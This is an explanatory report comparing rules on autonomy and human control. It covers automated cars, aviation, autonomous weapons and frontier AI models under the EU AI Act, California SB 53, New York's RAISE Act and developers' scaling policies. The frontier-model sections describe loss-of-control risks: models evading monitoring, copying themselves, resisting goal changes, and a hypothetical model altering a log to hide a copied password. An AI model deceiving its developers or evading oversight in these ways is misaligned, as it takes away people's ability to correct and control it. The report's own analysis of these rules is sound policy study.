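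The regulation sorts features by who performs the fallback. ADSF-1 covers features that rely on a fallback user, and ADSF-2 covers the rest. In April 2026 SAE asked the drafters to correct a passage in the accompanying guidance which implied that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard when they stop. SAE's wording, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), requires features in both classes to aim to stop in a safe place, in line with traffic rules, once they leave their operating domain.

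Governments were already trying to repair the handover rules before the regulation took effect. In late September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The regulation lets a system hand over control to a user who is "suitably engaged". The proposals would change how the car judges this:

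- The user would have to be physically able to operate the controls, in place of a requirement to touch the steering wheel.
- The car would accept glances at several relevant areas, such as a mirror and the road ahead, rather than at only one.
- The user would have to show an appropriate response to the transfer of control.

If the time ran out before the user was ready, the car would have to cancel the handover and stop safely. During a handover, the automation would give up control gradually and could take some back if the car began to respond dangerously. These are only proposals, but they identify a real weakness in checking for a hand on the wheel, which is easy to detect but is weak evidence that the user knows there is a lorry in the next lane. It is a proxy threshold, much like the click a claims handler makes on an unread draft.

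The sponsors of one proposal worry that the regulation could be misread as requiring a driverless car to begin handing over control whenever a user asks. They want the car to check first that the user is available to drive. Someone who took a driverless car home because they had been drinking, for example, should not be able to take over on request. A button that stops the car would serve that passenger much better than one that lets them drive.

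When a car has no user on board, the person in control may be in an office. A British paper of October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four activities often called "remote operation". A remote worker may disable the driving system, observe a fleet, give a car information while it continues to drive itself, or drive the car from a distance. Only in the last case has a human taken over the driving. The paper also raises the possibility of new requirements for a car that expects remote help and doesn't get it. Such requirements would matter for a car that has stopped in a tunnel with no signal.

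### The UK's self-driving test

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses its own test instead of SAE's numbered levels. Part 1, which contains the test and the authorisation system, was still not in force in June 2026. For example, a manufacturer might seek authorisation under Part 1 for a feature that drives on motorways.

The car must first satisfy the "self-driving test" in section 1. The manufacturer must intend a feature of the car to let it travel autonomously, and the car must be able to do so safely and legally. The transport minister assesses this for particular locations and circumstances. A car may therefore pass for motorways in dry weather but fail in snow, so its legal class depends partly on where and in what conditions it drives.

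Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" if equipment, rather than an individual, is controlling its motion and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The second condition is SAE's line between levels 2 and 3. A car that steers itself perfectly therefore doesn't travel autonomously if its driver has to keep watching.

The definition doesn't specify where the individual has to be. If an employee in a control room watches the car's cameras with a hand on the remote brake, the car isn't travelling autonomously. If the employee only answers when the car asks whether it may pass a parked van, it probably is. Both cases involve the same number of people and perhaps the same software, but the company relies on someone to notice danger only in the first.

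The car also has to be safe enough. Section 2 requires the minister to write a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve before anyone can authorise a car. In writing the principles, the minister must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

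The first of these is a higher bar than the average driver's safety record, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or reading messages. A system could cause fewer crashes per kilometre than the average and still fall short of a careful driver. The second concerns the whole road network, and a system could meet the first but fail the second. Suppose automated cars crash 20% less often per kilometre than the cars they replace, but people travel 30% further because they can work on the way. Crashes would then rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The Act doesn't specify whether "road safety" means crashes per kilometre or total crashes, so the minister's statement will have to settle it.

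If the minister is satisfied, the authorisation must specify the feature, how a person turns it on and off, and where and in what conditions it may drive. It must also name a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which takes general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The company must be reputable, adequately financed and competent to do the job. The Act gives a regulator a particular firm to pursue, which many schemes for other kinds of AI do not do.

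The UK Act classes each feature as either "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". The motorway feature belongs in the first class, because somebody has to drive the car to and from the motorway. This division differs slightly from SAE's line between levels 3 and 4. Newly Possible distinguishes trips on which a person may have to drive to stay safe from trips on which a person may have to drive only to reach the destination. A trip using a level 4 motorway feature that can park the car at the last exit is of the second kind. SAE would group this feature with driverless taxis, because it performs its own fallback, while the UK Act would group it with level 3 cars, because the journey still needs a driver.

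Section 7 sets out what the minister's requirements should achieve for user-in-charge features that have to issue transition demands. Anyone who might legally be in charge, including a person with a disability, must be able to notice the demand. The period after the demand must be long enough for that person to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving itself safely and legally until the period ends, then give a further alert and deal safely with a user who hasn't responded. The Act gives no number of seconds, so the minister can require more time at 110 km/h than at 40 km/h, but a manufacturer can't tell from the Act alone whether its design will pass.

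Journeys without a user in charge would also need a licensed operator if the minister sets up the licensing scheme the Act allows. The operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

### Who answers for a speeding car

In sections 46 and 47, the UK Parliament also changed who commits an offence when an authorised car breaks the traffic rules. The user-in-charge is the person in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while an authorised feature is engaged. Subject to the exceptions in section 48, that person commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. If the motorway feature breaks the speed limit, the person reading in the driving seat is not guilty of speeding. The immunity concerns the way the car is driven, so it wouldn't obviously help someone whose car was uninsured.

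Responsibility moves to the company, which faces regulatory action rather than the criminal liability a driver would face. The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic infraction, without the company's agreement. This gives the company a much stronger reason to fix the software than a fine for one motorist would.

The rule follows from the definition of "autonomously". If the law doesn't require people to watch the road, punishing them for what they failed to see would be unfair. The handover is harder because for some seconds the car is still driving while the person has a duty to prepare to take over. Responsibility for a crash may then depend on when the demand began and when the person took the wheel, as recorded in the log.

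Other laws have not settled whether a machine can be the driver. The UN road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 seem to assume a human driver, according to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*. An article added later to the 1968 convention treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a compliant system is operating, without making the system the driver. Legislators can therefore permit driverless cars without deciding whether the system is the driver, as long as they make somebody else responsible.

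### Why a manufacturer may prefer level 2

A manufacturer that calls its system level 2 keeps the driver responsible and avoids most of the rules described so far. It needs no approval for an automated driving system, and the new UN framework doesn't cover assisted driving. It can also offer the feature on far more roads, since the driver makes up for whatever the system can't do. But it gives up the right to tell customers that they may look away.

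The manufacturer has a lot of influence over a car's automation level. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, iTeh Standards' extract from the joint ISO and SAE standard, bases the level on the role the design gives each party, not on what each actually does. A level 2 car remains level 2 even if its driver falls asleep. This is reasonable, since otherwise drivers could change a vehicle's legal class by misbehaving. But it also means a system can stay in the less regulated class while a large share of its users treat it as more automated than it is.

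The UN rules for level 2 systems, as published by EUR-Lex, state that an assistance system may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules, and treat the driver's continued involvement as making up for that. They also state that the better the system is, the more the driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it, which would weaken the supervision that the design relies on for safety.

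A commuter who drives 50 kilometres on 200 days a year covers 10,000 kilometres. If the system needs correcting every 10 kilometres, the commuter does so five times a day and stays in practice. If an improved version needs correcting once every 10,000 kilometres, the commuter has to watch for a year to catch one mistake. The improved system makes far fewer errors, but the commuter is more likely to miss each one. Whether the car is safer overall depends on which effect is larger, and the level 2 label doesn't show that.

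Marketing can make the problem worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla for using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for systems that needed a supervising driver. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. The case deals with the gap between what a manufacturer tells the regulator and what it tells customers. It didn't move the cars into a higher class, so a company can comply by choosing more modest names without changing the system.

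The UK Act combines the two approaches. It sets a test for authorising vehicles and restricts how companies may market vehicles that are not authorised. A manufacturer would then have to either present the car as self-driving, and provide the evidence and accept the responsibility this requires, or tell buyers plainly that they have to watch the road.

### EASA's three levels for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI in aviation by how people and machines divide the work. At level 1, the system assists a human, for instance by suggesting a diversion airport. At level 2, the two work as a team, and the system can make some decisions and take some actions under the human's direction. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the system acts largely on its own. A level 3 aircraft system would therefore be closer to a level 4 car than to a level 3 car, so a law that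 used "level 3" without naming the scale would be ambiguous.

An applicant at level 1 must show that the system learned its task properly and that its user can understand the output. Level 2 also requires evidence about teamwork, such as whether the pilot and system share an understanding of the situation and can pass tasks between them. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only these two levels, so it gave manufacturers no settled way to show that a level 3 system was safe.

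The time available to take over also varies more in the air than on the road. A pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes to understand why an autopilot has disconnected, while one about to land has seconds. A car can reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, but an aircraft has to land, so the system, or the person who takes over from it, must keep flying competently until the aircraft reaches a runway.

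## Weapons: selecting and engaging targets without an operator

A warship's crew may have little more than a minute to respond to an incoming missile, and less for each one if several arrive together. Navies therefore want defences that can fire without a person approving every shot. The US military's rules for such weapons depend mainly on who selects the target. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 the states discussing one agreed only to develop some kind of instrument by 2028.

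### Three classes of weapon

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is an internal policy that binds the department's own staff. It isn't a statute. It defines three classes:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
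- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets itself, but its design lets an operator step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A weapon can still count as autonomous if an operator has the power to veto its attacks. Similarly, careful review doesn't exempt a system used for decisions about people from Colorado's regulation.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank possible targets, determine when to fire and steer itself, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group. A missile is semi-autonomous if an officer sends it against the flotilla now leaving a certain harbour and it picks one of the four ships. It is autonomous if the officer sends it to find and attack any ship of a given model, because the directive doesn't treat a type of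 target as a specific group.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the missile finds only the selected targets. The classification therefore depends partly on how a crew fires the missile. The same missile may find only the chosen ship in an empty sea but a dozen possible targets in a busy strait.

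A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if the department *intends* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone whose software can select its own targets might meet both definitions. It is exempt from senior review if the department does not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. If engineers later add a mode intended for autonomous use, the drone needs review unless another exemption applies.

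*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the 2012 versions of these definitions have been widely used in the international debate because there is no agreed definition.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. If the department changes an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment so substantially that it falls outside the original approval, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

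Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and select only equipment as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

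An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and ordinary approval. The directive does not apply at all to some systems, including cyber weapons and mines, even though a mine attacks without an operator choosing the victim.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it had made an armed robot dog easier to develop, provided that the weapon defends the robot against equipment and not people. The reason for the exemption is weaker for uncrewed vehicles than for crewed ones, because a crew that waits for a committee's approval before it can defend itself may die, whereas the army may lose only the robot if a robot dog has no gun.

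Senior officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to publish its decisions. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Without either, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews have stopped any weapon.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

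The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the phrase or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which people often misread as requiring a "human in the loop". A commander may exercise the necessary judgment in deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

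The directive sets conditions that make this judgment possible. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing, roughly as an automated car stops when it leaves its operating domain. Operators need training, feedback on what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

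Before development, the senior officials check that the design allows for human judgment and that there are plans for realistic testing. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon, its controls and the training have worked together in practice. Testing must include an enemy who adapts, for example by using decoys, and must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify.

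In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how Pentagon teams apply a separate set of principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and other military tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. These answers give some reason to doubt that the monitoring the directive requires before fielding will be ready when these projects need it. They don't prove that anyone broke the directive, because the sample is small and some projects were at an early stage.

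### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without publishing it.

The Bloomberg report *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, describes revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine sets out an expected move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true if the official was describing only current practice, but the direction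 of change, toward AI initiating more actions, is fairly clear.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked in particular about any changes that would compress testing or limit commanders' judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" already removed the requirement for human judgment. If so, the memo conflicts with the 2023 directive, and the update will have to settle which applies.

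The White House memorandum requires AI used for national security to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to observe how a system runs and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary. The definition doesn't specify who must have that ability or how quickly they must be able to act. A navy that studies a mistaken missile launch and fixes the software the following week has taken corrective action, but it hasn't prevented the harm from that launch.

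The memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" and took coercive action against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic had in effect set its own autonomy threshold by contract, and the government held that a supplier shouldn't be able to do so.

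### The UN talks and the two-tier approach

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They didn't agree to negotiate a treaty.

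Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no state has a veto, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

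Supporters of regulation mostly favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, expects the two years of work to help decide which weapons belong in each tier, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. The treaty would also require states to restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons.

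The ban on weapons that directly target people would apply however accurately a weapon identified enemy soldiers. The ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on what a weapon's users can know about its effects, rather than on its error rate. A weapon that misses one shot in twenty under all conditions is inaccurate but fairly predictable, while one that never misses in tests may still be unpredictable when it encounters a new kind of ship. A treaty would need some way to determine how much uncertainty is acceptable.

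The obvious limits on weapons in the restricted tier concern what they may attack, how long they stay active, what area they cover and whether somebody supervises them. The US directive already covers all four to some extent. A treaty would also stop a government from waiving the limits whenever it judged the need urgent.

US policy documents suggest why the government is reluctant to accept that. The revised targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. A navy that requires human approval for every shot may lose ships to an enemy that doesn't. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that the law of war already applies to these weapons, so a new one would add little to a proper legal review.

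The argument from speed is strong for missile defence, where waiting can be fatal and the target is a machine. It is much weaker for a drone that hunts people over several hours, because an operator would often have time to decide. A country at war may still accept binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

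Some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to move the talks to a forum that doesn't need consensus, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Willing states could then agree on strict rules, but these wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include some of the largest arms producers.

### A ship's missile defence under both schemes

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 90 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together, an officer who considers them one at a time has nine seconds for each.

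The ship's defence system has three modes. In selection mode, it tracks the missiles and recommends an order in which to engage them, but the officer chooses which ones to engage. In supervised mode, the system chooses and fires while the officer watches and can press a button to stop it. In unsupervised mode, it chooses and fires, and nobody can intervene.

| Mode | US directive | Red Cross proposal |
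|---|---|---|
| Selection | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Probably outside |
| Supervised | Autonomous but exempt from senior review | Restricted, if predictable |
| Unsupervised | Autonomous, two senior reviews | Restricted, if predictable |

The table treats each mode as if it were a separate product. Supervised mode is exempt because the ship has a crew, the targets are missiles and the attack leaves little time to respond. Unsupervised mode is not exempt, even though the targets and the danger are the same. If the navy intends to use all three modes on one ship, the whole system needs senior review. A captain whose system is approved only for supervised use can't switch to unsupervised mode in battle without the specific approval the directive requires.

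Under the Red Cross proposal, removing the officer doesn't by itself make the weapon illegal. A system that fires only at fast, low-flying objects over open sea may be predictable enough without supervision. The same system may not be predictable enough in a narrow strait with helicopters and civilian aircraft nearby, and adding an officer with nine seconds per target wouldn't necessarily change that. Predictability would then depend mostly on the limits on where and when the system operates.

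Supervision is less reliable on an uncrewed ship. The ship's defence system can still qualify for a US exemption if an operator on shore can stop its attacks, but this requires a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. Unless the system holds fire when the link fails, it will operate unsupervised, and the operator won't be able to stop a mistaken attack.

### "Meaningful human control" as a cut-off

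Many governments and campaigners would rather base the rules on the quality of human control than on a list of functions, but they describe that control differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with British doctrine, which refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies when control becomes inadequate.

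Some attacks would fail a requirement for human control on almost any reading of it. Suppose a commander launches drones over an area that may contain civilians, and nobody on the staff can explain how the drones choose targets. The commander cannot anticipate what they will attack and has no way to recall them.

A weapon is much harder to classify when people can either stop its mistakes or limit them in advance, but not both. Suppose captain A runs a ship's defence system in supervised mode and has nine seconds to judge each of ten missiles. Captain B runs it unsupervised, but has first checked the air traffic, limited the system to objects flying faster than 250 metres a second and lower than 50 metres, and set it to switch off after 20 minutes. Captain A can stop a mistake but may not notice it, while captain B has made several kinds of mistake unlikely but can't stop one that happens.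 Only captain A would meet a standard that requires a veto, but perhaps only captain B would meet one that requires the captain to understand what the weapon will attack. If a treaty didn't specify which standard applied, each navy could choose the one that suited its equipment.

Compliance is also hard to verify. A missile leaves the same trail whether an officer or a program launched it, and supervised and unsupervised modes may differ by one software setting. A navy could demonstrate supervised mode to an inspector and change the setting the next day. Launch logs would help, but few navies would show them to a rival because they would also reveal how the ship defends itself.

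Inspectors could sometimes establish that a weapon lacks human control. If a drone has no radio receiver, for example, nobody can call it back after launch. But a receiver doesn't prove that anyone uses it, so an inspection could expose only the crudest violations.

The difficulty of verifying compliance is a serious objection to a treaty that states would obey only if they could check on each other. It matters less for a rule that works mainly through a state's own procedures and through investigations after an attack. Compliance with the ban on deliberately attacking civilians is also hard to verify in advance, but the ban gives soldiers a reason to refuse an order and prosecutors a basis for a case. A government reviewing its own weapons has the software, the logs and the crew, so it can test whether an officer notices a false target within nine seconds.

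## Frontier models in current law: compute sets the class, developers set the autonomy thresholds

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, start from the amount of computation a developer used in training, whereas the Pentagon classifies a weapon by what it does once activated. The EU, California and New York require developers of frontier models to address the risk that a model escapes human control, but let each developer decide what level of autonomy is unacceptable.

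### How a model enters the EU's systemic-risk class

The EU's AI Act formally classifies general-purpose models by capability. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model's classification depends partly on what competitors have built.

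Defining the class relative to the most advanced models is a poor fit for loss-of-control risk. A model that can evade its developer's monitoring doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. Yet a developer that releases an equally capable model two years later can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced and should stay out of the class.

*Article 52*, also published by the European Commission, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the test or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because a developer can estimate training compute in advance, it may have to notify the Commission before there is a finished model to test. This gives the regulator time to prepare, but nobody can yet say much about how controllable the model will be.

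A provider can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification, but the model stays in the class if the Commission finds them too weak.

The European Commission has said it could add other thresholds as well as change the 10^25 figure. Article 51 also lets it add benchmarks and indicators, so it could probably add a measure of autonomous work without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

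### Autonomy as a ground for designation

The Commission can also decide to put a model in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. *Recital 111* lists some of the criteria, including the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it has access to. Annex XIII contains the full criteria and puts autonomy and tools under point (e), on benchmarks and evaluations of capability.

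A model's autonomy can decide whether it is classified as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. But Annex XIII of the Act doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough. It gives no success rate, task length or number of unsupervised steps, and companies have no official way to measure autonomy. By contrast, under the same annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

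Suppose a developer trains a fairly small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, much of it spent on teaching the model to operate a computer for hours at a time. The model falls below the compute threshold, so the developer has no presumption to rebut. The Commission could still designate it, but only if someone noticed the model and tested it. A model trained with five times as much compute would be in the class from the start, even if it were very poor at using tools.

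The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. As of early December 2026, no designation based on Annex XIII appears to be public. The autonomy criterion is in force, but there seems to be no public example of how much autonomy a model needs to meet it.

Access to tools is also an awkward criterion for classifying a model. The same model may have no tools in one company's chatbot but control a payment system in another company's product. The provider can test how well the model uses tools, but the customer often chooses which tools to connect, and may do so long after the provider has notified the Commission.

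### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Once a model is in the class, the Act requires its provider to assess and reduce systemic risks. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that a provider can follow to show compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

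The Code requires every signatory with a model in the class to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A provider must assess this risk even if it seems speculative.

To assess it, the provider has to look at three kinds of evidence:

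- what the model is able to do, including operating autonomously, making long-term plans, evading human oversight, copying itself and automating AI research
- what the model tends to do, including resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems
- the circumstances in which people use it, including the tools it can reach and how closely anyone supervises it

The Code covers both a model's ability to hide its actions from a monitor and its tendency to try, because a model may have the ability and almost never use it, or may try often and fail for lack of skill. It also requires the provider to test the model inside larger systems with tools, because a model that answers single questions harmlessly may behave differently when it works towards a goal for several hours.

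The provider then compares the results with its own risk tiers. The Code requires these tiers to be measurable and defined by capabilities, though the provider may add the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the provider decides in advance what would count as a more dangerous model. The provider must also explain when it would accept the risk, with a safety margin for testing errors and future improvements. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, the provider must restrict the model or keep it off the market, and must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

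The Code lets providers set their own tiers. One provider could set its next tier at completing software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and another could choose forty hours. A third could instead count how often the model disables a monitor in a hundred trials. All three tiers would be measurable, but the same model might cross one and not the others.

The Code gives even less guidance on what to do about loss of control. Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific measures in it for controlling agents, such as oversight protocols or emergency stops at the level of the model, beyond a brief reference to making the model's reasoning transparent. Providers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and justify the choice.

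The Code requires providers to decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. An assurance team that can't get computing time to rerun a test, for example, would have to rely on the product team's result.

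The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of which dealt with model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. The requests show that the AI Office is checking, but not whether it would reject a provider's tier for being too lenient.

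### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The total therefore includes teaching a model to act as an agent, but not connecting the finished model to a payment system.

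All of these developers must report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Revenue is a proxy for the ability to pay for this work, but it has little to do with danger, since a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a rich investor could train the same model.

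SB 53 treats loss of control as a kind of harm that developers have to plan for and report. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as theft if a human did it.

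The definition of a reportable incident is broader. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Suppose a model working inside the company alters a log to hide that it has copied a password. If this meets the risk condition, the developer has 15 days to report it. If the same thing happens in a test that invites the model to cheat, the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident. This exception is sensible because the most thorough testers would otherwise have to report the most incidents, but it also gives developers some room to argue about what a test was designed to do.

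The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach, including the 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test, but shortens the general deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also uses compute and revenue to determine which developers it covers.

| Law | How a developer or model enters | Role of loss of control |
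|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | One of four risks to assess before release |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Part of the definitions of catastrophic risk and incident |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with faster reporting |

None of these laws classifies a model as frontier simply because it evades control. SB 53 would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it repeatedly deceived its developer, because it falls below the law's compute threshold.

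### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2026

The statutes contain little on autonomy, so the detailed thresholds are in policies that developers write for themselves. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model would reach the third level if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, defined as a 50% overall success rate on a set of test tasks. Anthropic would then need much stronger protection against theft of the model and stricter conditions for releasing it. The company promised to pause training if it wasn't ready to meet these requirements.

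In October 2024 Anthropic replaced self-replication with AI research as its main autonomy threshold. The ability to do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours remained only as a checkpoint that called for further testing and preparation. In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two.

A model would cross Anthropic's lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, fully remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to apply its third-level security and explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model would cross the upper threshold, which requires even stronger security, if it dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic measured this progress by the effective compute behind the best models, which also counts better algorithms, and estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year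 from 2018 to 2024. Two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35 = 1,225), would cross the threshold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, changed the role of thresholds. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and it dropped the company's general promise to pause when safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic now relies largely on published reports that assess the risk of its models and describe its safeguards.

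One of the new thresholds, for sabotage, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. It is unusual because it depends partly on how a model is used and what it is permitted to do. The same model could meet the threshold inside Anthropic, where it may write much of the company's code, but not in a customer's spelling checker. This describes the danger better than a test score does, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they can't see what access the company has given the model.

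### OpenAI's move from autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI made "model autonomy" one of four risk categories in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model would reach the "high" level if it could carry out open-ended, unfamiliar machine-learning tasks on a real codebase well enough to be a significant step towards improving itself. It would reach "critical" if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, get past OpenAI's existing security to steal its own parameters, or conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI would not release a model still at "high" after safeguards, and it would stop developing one still at "critical".

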